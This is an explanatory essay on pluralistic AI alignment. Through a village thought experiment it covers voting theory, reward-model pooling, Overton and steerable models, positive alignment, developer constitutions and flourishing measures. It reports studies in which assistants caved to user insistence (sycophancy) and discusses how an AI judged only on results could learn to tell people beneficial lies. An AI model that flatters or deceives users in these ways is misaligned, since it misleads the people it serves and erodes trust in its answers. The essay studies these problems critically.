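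Villagers behind the veil still have to decide how much risk to take. Suppose they are choosing between letting the AI do all the work and a compromise that leaves the trades to people. Full automation is worth 95 to each of the sixty, 50 to each of the thirty and 10 to each of the ten. The compromise is worth 70, 70 and 60. The average is 73 for automation and 69 for the compromise, so a villager who goes by the average will pick automation. Rawls thought people should guard against the worst position, which is worth 10 under automation and 60 under the compromise. Using these numbers also requires some way of measuring how well each life goes, which is part of what the villagers disagree about.

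The remaining route is *social choice*, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. An AI could continually add up people's preferences, or people could discuss and vote on its principles. A vote can give those principles legitimacy because people have actually endorsed them, not just hypothetically behind a veil of ignorance. But methods of combining views have limits that no design can remove.

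### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose opinion in the village were more evenly divided. Forty people rank leisure first, then the trades, then no AI. Thirty-five rank the trades first, then no AI, then leisure. The other twenty-five rank no AI first, then leisure, then the trades, perhaps because they think partly depending on a machine is the worst arrangement.

If the villagers vote on two options at a time, leisure beats the trades by 65 to 35, the trades beat having no AI by 75 to 25, and having no AI beats leisure by 60 to 40. No option beats both of the others, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore influence the result. If the first vote is between leisure and the trades, leisure wins and then loses to having no AI. If the first vote is between leisure and having no AI, having no AI wins and then loses to the trades.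 An AI that set the order could get any of the three results without falsifying any votes.

Kenneth Arrow's proof, which Yampolskiy used to argue for private worlds, concerns whether any other method could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that a method should meet:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
2. It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
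3. If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. There is no dictator, somebody whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.
5. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, a points system, fails the fifth, as the actual village shows. Each person gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. Suppose the sixty rank leisure first, the trades second and no AI third. The thirty rank the trades first, no AI second and leisure third, and the ten rank no AI first, the trades second and leisure third. Leisure gets 120 points, the trades 130 and no AI 50, so the trades win. Now suppose the thirty decide that leisure would be better than no AI. Leisure rises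 to 150 points and wins, although nobody has changed her mind about whether leisure is better than the trades.

Arrow's theorem concerns methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, so it doesn't show that the will of the people is an illusion, as some writers have concluded. People's rankings often follow a pattern. If we order the options by how much work the AI does, and everyone prefers options closer to her favourite, majority voting never produces a cycle. The cycle above arose only because twenty-five people ranked the middle option, the trades, last. If they had ranked it second, it would have beaten both alternatives.

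The theorem also assumes that the method uses only how people rank the options, not how strongly they feel. Arrow thought adding one person's satisfaction to another's made no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks outcomes may use more information, such as comparable measures of welfare or of people's capabilities. An AI that could measure welfare accurately would not face Arrow's impossibility. But the hedonist would want it to measure pleasure and the perfectionist would want it to measure achievement, so people would have to agree on the measure before they could use it to settle their disagreement.

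Sen proved in 1970 that even respecting unanimous wishes can conflict with leaving people free to run their own lives. Suppose the village has one spare AI assistant, which could go to the potter, her idle neighbour or nobody. The potter would prefer that nobody had it, but would rather take it herself than let it make him lazier. The neighbour would most like her to take it, but would rather have it himself than leave it unused. If each is free to accept or refuse the assistant, leaving it unused ranks above giving it to the potter, and giving it to the neighbour ranks above leaving it unused. But both would rather the potter had it than the neighbour, so the ranking goes in a circle. The obvious way out is to give less weight to wishes about how other people live, even when everybody's wishes agree.

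### Overton, steerable and distributional models

Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* try to make AI systems serve people with different values instead of following one averaged set of values. Most of their work concerns large language models, the systems behind AI assistants. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

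An *Overton* model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model faithfully reflects a particular value or perspective when someone asks it to. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

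Suppose the villagers ask how to use their AI. A model trained to give the answer that most of them prefer will always recommend leisure. An Overton model will explain all three views. A steerable model will argue for the trades if the potter asks it to, and for no AI if one of the ten asks. In 100 conversations, a distributional model will recommend leisure about 60 times, the trades about 30 times and no AI about 10 times.

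Overton answers are useful for advice because the potter can compare the arguments. Steerable models are better for helping her write a speech. Distributional models can predict a vote or try out a survey, but they are an odd choice for advice. If the potter asks once, she has a 60 per cent chance of hearing that leisure is best, and she can't tell from the answer that it might have been different on another day.

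### How pooled training hides disagreement

Developers usually train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the assistant learns to give answers that score highly on a reward model trained on these comparisons, much like the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested. The reward model commonly assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

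1/(1 + e^−(a − b)),

where *a* and *b* are the answers' scores. If 60 per cent of the villagers' comparisons favour leisure over the trades, leisure gets a score about 0.4 higher. The gap would be the same if all 100 villagers were undecided and leaned slightly towards leisure. So the scores don't reveal whether the village contains a settled minority or just a lot of doubt. An assistant trained only to maximise the score will recommend leisure every time in both cases. As Sorensen and colleagues put it, such methods treat human variation as noise.

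Pooled training may not even produce the majority's answer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that when groups' preferences differ in ways the reward model can't detect, this training in effect uses a Borda count. With the rankings given earlier, an assistant trained on comparisons of all three answers would recommend the trades, even though 60 of the 100 villagers prefer leisure.

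Sorensen and colleagues suggest modelling each person or group separately, like a jury, and then combining the results by an explicit rule. One family of rules is

w = (average of *j*^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α)),

where *j* is how good an outcome is for each juror and α sets how much inequality matters. When α is 0, *w* is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the rule uses the geometric mean, and as α grows, *w* approaches the value for the worst-off person. In the earlier example, automation beats the compromise by 73 to 69 when α is 0, but loses by 63 to 69 when α is 1. The rule doesn't settle the villagers' disagreement, but it does show them which number they are disagreeing about. A follower of Berlin would object that if goods have no common measure, no formula of this kind can be right. Sorensen and colleagues admit that their approach assumes otherwise, and that most of machine learning is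 incompatible with the view that values can't be traded off.

### How well models represent different values

Early evidence suggested that alignment training makes models less representative of people's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues compared models from three families before and after this training. They asked multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and measured how far each model's answers were from those of people in particular countries. A distance of zero means an identical spread of answers, and the distance between Japanese and American answers was 0.26. After training, one version of Llama 2 went from 0.37 to 0.53 for Americans and from 0.40 to 0.55 for the Japanese. GPT-3 hardly changed, going from 0.40 to 0.42 for Americans. The trained models also concentrated their answers on fewer options. These models are now old, and the study didn't isolate which part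 of the training was responsible.

Later work has tried to restore the variety. In a method called Modular Pluralism, a main model uses the output of smaller models trained on different communities, and another model may then summarise the results. *VITAL* (2025) tested this on health questions about which people's values differ, and found that simply prompting the main model consistently covered the range of views better and also outperformed the more elaborate methods overall. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several defensible views without the help of community models or a summariser.

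These results are encouraging for Overton answers, which only require knowing what people think. Steering is harder to assess, because a model can reach the expected answer for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models that were meant to apply particular organisations' policies. In one area, models were about equally accurate even though their decision processes followed the intended values to very different degrees. Similarly, a model asked to speak for the thirty might argue for the trades because it assumes craftspeople need exercise, and nobody would notice until the village had to decide about a trade that people do sitting down.

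The test data can also distort the result. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often use public opinion surveys, but one dataset, PERSONA, simulates 1,500 users with invented profiles. Simulated users are cheap, but their opinions are a model's predictions of what such people think. A model could pass the test by making the same predictions, and its answers might still not match the real potter's views.

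### When a user pushes back

An AI that always agrees with the person it is talking to would pass the distributional test without giving any villager an argument against her own view. It would tell the sixty that leisure is best, the thirty that trades are best and the ten that the village should have no AI. Across 100 conversations, its answers would match the village's views exactly.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue on these grounds that pluralism depends mainly on how a model handles disagreement within a conversation, and that covering many views is not enough. They say the model should acknowledge that its view is one among several (*scoping*), point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones (*signalling*), and change its position only for a reason, not because the user is annoyed (*repair*).

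To test this, they wrote 198 two-part exchanges on health, money, civic life, relationships, work and disputed facts. In each, the user asked for guidance while expressing a view, then insisted on a stronger version without new evidence. Three paid annotators from outside the team judged the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of the exchanges. When it changed its position, the annotators judged that it had a good reason 18 per cent of the time and simply gave in 49 per cent of the time. Scoping fell from 25 per cent of first replies to 12 per cent of second ones. A May 2024 version of GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the exchanges, moved towards the user's view in 81 per cent of them.

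Vishwarupe and colleagues call their study illustrative, and its scoring gives further reasons for caution. They told annotators to count unclear cases as giving in. This makes the models look worse, but the paper says it makes them look better. The paper also multiplies the scores for the three behaviours into a single score, and reports an average of 0.21 for Claude. That is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because only 12 per cent of second replies had any scoping and the rest score zero. The separate rates for each behaviour are more informative than the combined score.

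A deeper objection is that insistence can be a reason. A user who insists that a false medical claim is true gives the model no new evidence about medicine, but when the potter says for the second time that she wants to keep her workshop, she shows that she cares about it. On the desire account, this bears directly on what is good for her. The models scored lowest on relationships and work, where insistence is most likely to show what a person cares about. An AI could present the argument for leisure once and then help her with her glazes, without telling her that she had been right all along.

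People who value different things will want an AI to challenge them to different degrees. A perfectionist would welcome an assistant that made the potter defend her view, because defending it exercises her judgement. A hedonist would care only whether the argument made her happier in the end. Someone with the communal outlook of the *Mencius* might prefer the AI to encourage her to argue with her neighbours instead.

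### Who decides which views count

An Overton model needs someone to decide which answers are reasonable. If its developers include only views that at least 15 per cent of people hold, the model leaves out the view of the village's ten. A 5 per cent threshold would include that view, but it might also include the belief of six people that the river cures infections. Presenting this belief alongside the medical evidence would create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models could state how much support each answer has, though they note that models do this badly.

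Popularity is also a poor test of moral views, and Gabriel, like Yudkowsky, warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. A model could include unpopular views that have serious arguments behind them, but somebody would then have to judge which arguments are serious. Vishwarupe and colleagues face the same problem in deciding which reasons for changing one's mind are good. They point out that a strict judge might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while another would also accept personal experience or indigenous knowledge. They suggest reporting how the scores differ between judges instead of hiding the disagreement in an average.

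A steerable model raises the question of which views it should adopt. Suppose a few of the ten want to smash everyone else's machines, and a few of the sixty want to ban handwork as unsafe. A model could explain either view, or write a speech for it, without helping anyone carry it out. A shared AI needs this kind of limit, because it can't serve everyone while helping one group suppress another. Rawls set the limit at people who refuse to live with others on terms everybody could reasonably accept.

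People outside this line can object that it is a liberal standard they never agreed to, and they are right that it isn't neutral. It can still be justified to most of the village, because each group needs protection from the others and none can be sure of staying in power. This argument won't persuade a group that is certain it would win, but the rule has to bind that group too.

### One decision for everybody

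The AI can give 100 villagers 100 different answers about how to spend their days, but it can only open or close the river's sluice for everyone at once. None of the three kinds of pluralistic model is enough for a decision like this. Presenting all the views leaves the sluice where it is, and a steerable model needs someone to choose a view first. A distributional model would have to act at random, following the ten villagers in the minority on one day in ten, so nobody could plan a harvest around it.

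Libert and colleagues studied decisions of this kind by giving nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three scripted dilemmas in which the model had to act or decline to act. In one, a chemical leak was developing, but the model had been instructed to wait for legal approval. In another, it had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it had to decide whether to answer a question about data privacy directly or just supply a link. They treated either choice as defensible and tested only whether each model chose consistently. They wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran it 3,500 times per model, including versions with extra information that made one choice clearly right.

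At one level of seriousness, changing only the wording moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points in at least one dilemma. Consistency in one dilemma didn't predict consistency in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for consistency on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the privacy question. Models with different values could still get similar scores. On the privacy question, Claude almost always gave the details and Kimi K2.6 usually just supplied the link, yet both scored about 0.8.

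Libert and colleagues conclude that AI agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from three scripted dilemmas, especially as several models handled the chemical leak almost perfectly. But the results are a serious problem for any village that hopes to give its AI agreed principles. If rephrasing a report reverses the AI's decision, the villagers can't tell which principles it is following, and whoever words the report has more influence than the voters.

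The test also shows why an AI that acts needs different standards from one that talks. It gives a model a score of 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model takes the action, so a model that chooses each option about half the time scores near zero. An AI that opened the sluice 60 per cent of the time because 60 per cent of the villagers wanted it open would score only 0.04, although the same split would be perfect in a model meant to predict their votes.

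For shared decisions, the villagers therefore need a procedure that produces one answer and that the losers have reason to accept. They could vote, take turns, or bargain, with the thirty giving way on the sluice in return for keeping the mill. The AI could predict the effects of each option, explain every group's case to the others, and carry out the result. It should not choose the procedure, since a different voting rule could change the winner. The losers should be able to reopen the question when they have something new to say, and to leave if they keep losing. If the decision can't be reversed, as when the AI proposes to flood the valley where the ten live, reopening it won't help them. Before any vote, the villagers would therefore need to agree on which losses a majority may not impose.

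## An AI built to promote flourishing

A rule about which losses a majority may not impose would protect the villagers from one another, but an AI could follow every such rule and still do nothing to help them. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that help people live well. The sixteen authors, who write in their own names, include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

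### From preventing harm to doing good

Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI research with psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists mainly studied illness, and they learned to diagnose and treat a great deal of it. But no one can learn what a good life is from a list of symptoms, so some psychologists also began to study well-being, purpose and virtue, which they called positive psychology.

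On this comparison, AI research is still at the stage of treating illness. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, resist tricks and stay under human control, which the paper calls negative alignment. This training has worked well for those purposes. The earliest language models refused almost no harmful requests, and recent ones refuse more than 97 per cent. It is also easier than promoting flourishing, because people can agree that a model shouldn't help build a bomb without agreeing about how to live.

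Laukkonen and colleagues picture a model's possible behaviour as a landscape, with the model as a ball that rolls towards low ground. Some valleys represent bad behaviour, such as flattery or manipulation, and safety training puts hills around them. That leaves a wide plain where the ball is out of danger but isn't heading anywhere useful. Positive alignment would add good valleys for it to roll into. The researchers hope that a model drawn towards helping people grow would avoid flattery without a separate rule against it, so developers would not have to find and fix each fault after it had hurt somebody.

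The paper supports this hope with another analogy, to exercises from positive psychology, which can reduce psychiatric symptoms as well as raise well-being. It reports no experiment in which a model trained this way flattered people less, so for now the idea is a plausible guess.

The paper makes a better case that preventing harm was never neutral. Most models will refuse to help build a bomb but may help a farmer run a factory farm more efficiently. Somebody decided that only the first counts as harm, and many people would disagree.

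### Flourishing as the user defines it

Laukkonen and colleagues sort theories of well-being into hedonism, desire accounts, objective lists and perfectionism, and don't choose among them. They expect the things these theories value to support one another. For example, a potter who develops patience makes better bowls, which is what she wanted, and is happier.

This often happens, but the paper later concedes that the parts of a good life don't reliably go together. A powerful AI could give the potter the bowls and the happiness without the patience.

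The paper proposes letting users and communities say what flourishing means for them. It compares the AI to a good lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client and offers guidance but leaves the final decision to the client. Some people could choose an AI that simply follows instructions, while others could choose one that holds them to their long-term goals. The AI's influence counts as guidance if the user has authorised it and as imposition if somebody else has set the goals.

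Suppose one of the sixty villagers who want their days free chooses the AI that follows instructions and has it entertain him from morning to night. He has thought about it and is content. If flourishing is whatever he would choose on reflection, the AI promotes it by obeying him, but then the proposal is a desire account and no longer combines the four theories. If flourishing includes achievement or virtue whether he wants them or not, the AI respects his choice but fails to promote his flourishing. So in a case like this, an AI can be pluralistic and also promote flourishing only if the desire account is true. When the two aims conflict, Laukkonen and colleagues side with the user, and say that positive alignment without pluralism could become paternalism.

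The AI could still help this man without overruling him. The paper proposes that models admit uncertainty, point out trade-offs and invite people to reflect. He could easily decline the invitation, and it would help him if he had made a mistake. But it also favours people who like examining their lives over people who would rather not, and it would become nagging if the AI repeated it every morning.

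Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that no alignment is possible from a "view from nowhere", and that many people will find any version of it harmful. They suggest starting from goods that many cultures recognise, such as safety, relationships, control over one's life and membership of a moral community. They side with liberty and pluralism where a culture rejects those values. The proposal is therefore liberal, with a short list of goods attached. This seems reasonable, but it is no more neutral than the limit Rawls set.

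### Many centres of oversight

If a few companies chose one idea of flourishing for everyone, a mistake would reach billions of people. The paper argues that safety work might still succeed if it were run centrally, but that positive alignment can't, because knowledge of what makes a life good is scattered among the people living it. No company could write down in advance what people would want in every situation. The paper therefore calls for many institutions to share the work.

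Randomly chosen citizens could identify where a community agrees and disagrees. Local groups and professions could turn their norms into add-ons for a shared model. Companies and charities could sell add-ons too, so a parent might buy a homeschooling package or a user might install a free-speech module. Governments could set broad outcomes and license private regulators to check that they are met. Arbitrators could settle disputes between AIs with different values.

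There are small precedents. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to draft principles for a model. A model trained on those principles showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its rules where respondents disagreed with them, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. These exercises show that public input can alter a model, but they mostly concerned how an AI should behave and which risks matter, and the companies made the final decisions. Laukkonen and colleagues would like future exercises to ask what abilities an AI should cultivate in people.

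The market for add-ons would offer people more choice, but it would not by itself select the modules that are good for them. The paper itself criticises training on people's preferences because people often prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding, and they have the same preferences when they shop. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which people found flattering answers more trustworthy and were more likely to say they would return to the AI that gave them. If that holds outside the laboratory, a module that flatters will outsell one that builds character.

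Letting "users and communities decide" also leaves unclear whose idea of flourishing should prevail when a community and one of its members disagree. The paper relies on people being able to leave a group or start their own version of its rules, but a child whose parents buy the homeschooling package can do neither.

Some governments want to be the only centre, so a system of many centres needs some protection from its most powerful member. Chinese law requires generative AI to reflect the core socialist values set by the Communist Party, and researchers there have built tests to check whether models comply. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that AI in a liberal democracy should help people overcome missing information and bias while leaving them free to choose. They write less about protection from the most powerful centre than about how the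 smaller ones might cooperate.

### Aspirations instead of preferences

In *Position*, a paper for a workshop on pluralistic alignment, Kazeev and Phan (2026) worry more about what happens when communities do get an AI that shares their values. They think many of those values keep societies corrupt, poor or cruel, and that the people who hold them often wish for something better. In their view, an AI that faithfully represents every group's prejudices offers a choice of biases instead of removing bias.

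Kazeev and Phan want developers to train the kind of AI that people aspire to have when they think about it. Its goal would be competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call these four commitments a floor. Above the floor, they say, an AI should adapt freely, both in style and in real disagreements such as individualism against collectivism or growth against conservation. But it should not treat bribery as normal just because local people do.

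Their main argument is that values and institutions sustain each other. Where everyone expects employers to hire through family connections, an honest applicant loses, and her failure confirms the expectation. An AI that helped people use their connections would make the system work more smoothly and so last longer. They cite research suggesting that such values can outlast their causes by centuries. For example, the descendants of African populations that suffered most from the slave trade still trust others less.

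The survey evidence is more mixed than they suggest. They quote UNICEF figures showing that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide suffer violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30 per cent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In most places, an AI that represented what adults believe would not have to endorse hitting children. Roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that getting jobs through connections is common, and 68 per cent of Europeans say that bribes or connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. But these figures record what people think happens, and many of them may hate it. There is stronger evidence for their view in Iraq and Lebanon, where fewer than half of respondents said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, and in the many countries where most people reject homosexuality.

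These findings support the claim that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want. But they support the other claim, that representing people's considered values would be disastrous, only for some places and questions.

The floor may also be too low to do what Kazeev and Phan want. They say an AI must not endorse caste segregation or wife-beating, but someone can favour caste segregation without getting a fact wrong, telling a lie or breaking a law. Competence doesn't exclude it either, because they measure competence against the user's own goal. They define "lawfulness" as rules applying predictably to everyone, but a government could apply a cruel law just as predictably. Hitting children at home is still legal in more than 130 countries and territories. To rule out such practices, the floor needs a standard for how people may treat each other, such as bodily safety, which is on Laukkonen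 and colleagues' list.

Kazeev and Phan reply to the charge that the floor is merely Western by pointing to its benchmarks. We can check accuracy against the world and competence against results, but we can only poll people about gender roles. They admit that relying on such benchmarks is itself part of a tradition. Their reply works for accuracy and competence, but it makes the difficulty worse, because a rule against cruelty has no external benchmark either.

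The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Under both proposals, the villagers could choose between leisure and trades, and an AI could not simply give people whatever they reward. The papers differ mainly on how much a community may change its AI. Laukkonen and colleagues would give communities wide powers to shape their AI within safety limits, while Kazeev and Phan would not let any community vote for an AI that tells it comforting falsehoods.

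### The charge of paternalism

An AI that pursues good results instead of approval has a reason to deceive people for their own good. Kazeev and Phan raise this problem themselves. A patient who has too much faith in a treatment takes it more regularly, and a runner who overestimates herself trains harder. If an AI's makers judge it only by results, it will learn to tell lies that encourage this kind of overconfidence.

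They would make honesty an absolute rule instead of one more thing to weigh. A large enough benefit could outweigh any fixed penalty for lying, but this rule requires the AI to tell the truth however much good a lie would do. They would keep it even if people's extrapolated volition approved of kind lies.

This deals with paternalism by deception, but an AI can also be paternalistic while telling only the truth. Kazeev and Phan allow it to choose what to emphasise and when to say it, as an honest doctor may. But a doctor sees a patient a few times a year, while an AI might talk to the potter every day. So the AI would also need a rule against using emphasis to produce a decision she would object to if she saw how it had been done.

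They also move rather quickly from what people want in an AI to what people want in a life. Nearly everyone says they want an honest assistant. That is a good reason to build one, but it isn't evidence of whether the sixty privately want to work.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers already have to decide how much an assistant should care about its users' long-term good. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic issued in January 2026 and uses in training, the company asks Claude to help out of "genuine care for users' overall flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest". Claude should also respect a user's "right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a problem solved, it can say so but should then solve it their way.

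The document accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in programming, unless she has said she wants to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. If someone comes to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares whether she has other people to turn to.

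This is mostly a desire account, since it depends on what a person would endorse. But Anthropic also tells Claude to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone, which it says treats flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and supporting a person's growth as real care. These rules are sensible for an assistant, but they are also a short objective list, and not every tradition would write the same one. The *Mencius* admires teachers who correct people at length, and a hermit might not regard isolation as a harm.

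OpenAI gives more prominence to freedom. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* described the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's summary of an earlier version, said that models should help users "make their own best decisions". Models should avoid steering people with an agenda, be willing to explore any topic from any perspective, and offer criticism when appropriate. OpenAI takes the same approach to contested values, and it resembles the advice an Overton model would give.

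The document has since become warmer. Laukkonen and colleagues note that a December 2025 update included the instruction to "love humanity, be curious, be warm". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the 18 August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle relationships with teenagers and questions that rest on a false premise. These clarifications limit how far an assistant goes along with users whose judgement is still developing or who have a fact wrong.

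Neither company has a formula for weighing well-being against autonomy, and it is hard to see how they could. Anthropic admits that it finds it difficult to decide how much latitude to give users. These documents also state only what the companies intend. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations showed that a model can still agree too readily with people about their partners.

A business that builds a product on Claude can also give it instructions, such as not to discuss emotionally difficult topics. Anthropic wants Claude to comply if there is plausibly a good business reason, so a lonely villager's flourishing would depend partly on which product she was using.

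### The apprentice and the kiln

Suppose the potter's apprentice tells the AI in spring that he wants to be able to run the kiln on his own. In autumn, when he is tired and has a market coming up, he asks it for a complete firing schedule for thirty bowls. He wants the schedule now, but working it out himself would be better for his long-term aim.

With the AI's schedule, 28 of the 30 bowls survive. On his own, the apprentice would save 18 the first time, 21 the second, then 24 and 27, and after that he would match the AI. He would lose 10 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 22 more bowls by learning, and he would never make up the loss, because he never does better than the AI. The competent answer is always to hand over the schedule if his goal is bowls, and to teach him if his goal is skill. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how success is measured, but the apprentice has two goals, and they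 conflict tonight.

Under Anthropic's rules, his remark in spring matters because it shows that he might not endorse relying on the AI. How he runs the kiln is still his decision, so Claude should probably give him the schedule, explain the reason for each step and offer to let him plan the next firing. An assistant following OpenAI's principles would do much the same. Laukkonen and colleagues might go further, since they want models that can resist a passing wish when it conflicts with a goal the user has stated. Their AI might plan the heating and leave the cooling to him, but none of these assistants could pretend not to know the answer.

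Handing over the schedule with an explanation seems right for one evening. But if he asks every week for a year, he won't read the explanations and will still be unable to fire a kiln. The AI could do more only if he had agreed to it earlier. Suppose he told it in spring to refuse him complete schedules, and in autumn he says he has changed his mind. Like the young Russian in Parfit's example, he has tried to bind a later self who disagrees. Holding him to the agreement would overrule a competent adult about his own bowls, but giving in at once would make the agreement useless.

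A delay would be a fair compromise. He could decide in spring that any change of mind takes effect the next morning. If he asked for the schedule when he was tired at midnight, he would get it only if he still wanted it after breakfast. This gives weight to his settled wishes without letting the AI decide which of his selves is the real one.

A perfectionist would want the AI to teach the potter to fire a kiln even if he had never mentioned learning, because he would develop an ability that he wouldn't get from being handed a firing schedule. Neither company's document clearly supports withholding the schedule on those grounds. A hedonist would ask only whether the potter enjoys learning enough to make up for 22 broken bowls.

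### Measuring flourishing

To train an AI to promote flourishing, or to find out whether it has, its makers need to measure flourishing. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the sociologist Byron Johnson lead the largest attempt to measure it in people, the Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025. They surveyed more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and plan to question them every year for five years. The study's index has two questions on each of six subjects: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial security. People answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

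Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest. Several rich countries scored well on financial security but less well on meaning and relationships, and in many countries young adults scored lower than older people. Laukkonen and colleagues see common patterns in the study, such as the importance of social ties, but also trade-offs that vary with context. There is reason for some caution about the country ranking, because people in different cultures use rating scales differently. A modest person may rate her life a 6 when someone elsewhere would rate the same life a 9.

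The index includes something from every account. The question about happiness fits hedonism, and the one about life satisfaction comes close to a desire account, since people judge their lives by their own standards. Relationships and health are on most objective lists, and character fits perfectionism. Averaging the scores assumes that a point of happiness is worth a point of meaning, which Berlin would deny. A person who scores 9 for happiness and 3 for meaning gets the same average as someone with those scores reversed, though hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two lives.

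More importantly, all the answers are self-reported. The man whose friends secretly despise him would say he was content with his friendships. A person in Nozick's experience machine could score 10 on every question, including those about character. So the index covers the goods on an objective list but measures only how they seem to the person answering. This is a small fault in a survey of ordinary lives, where most friends are real, but it would be a serious one in a target for a powerful AI, because it might be easier to change how people's lives seem than to improve them.

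Other tests score the AI itself. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, from the American company Gloo, which makes technology for churches, uses the study's six subjects and adds faith and spirituality. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), Hilliard and colleagues gave 28 models 1,229 questions and had other language models grade many of the answers. The best model scored 72 out of 100, and models did worst on faith, character and meaning. Developers have since replaced those models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

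The benchmark combines the subjects with a geometric mean, so a low score on any one of them lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model that got 90 on six subjects and 30 on faith would have an ordinary average of about 81 but a geometric mean of about 77. This treats each subject as a necessary part of a good life, much like Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. A believer who accepts the Vatican's account may think that is correct, but a happy atheist with good friends would wonder why an assistant that suited her perfectly had failed. Laukkonen and colleagues mention another measure that includes wonder, humility and eternity, which would divide people in the same way.

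Laukkonen and colleagues point out that tests like these mostly grade single answers, and a good answer about friendship doesn't show that anybody made a friend. They would rather follow users for months or years to see whether an AI helped them grow or left them dependent. For quicker signs, they suggest asking whether people feel more in control, more capable and closer to others. They would also count a task as a success only if the user came away better able to do it alone or to check the AI's work.

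The apprentice could take that test by firing the kiln without help. One of the sixty would fail it because she has let the AI run her house for ten years and can't remember how the boiler works. She might still be healthy, cheerful and surrounded by friends. A perfectionist would say the test showed something was wrong, and she could answer that it measured an ability she never wanted.
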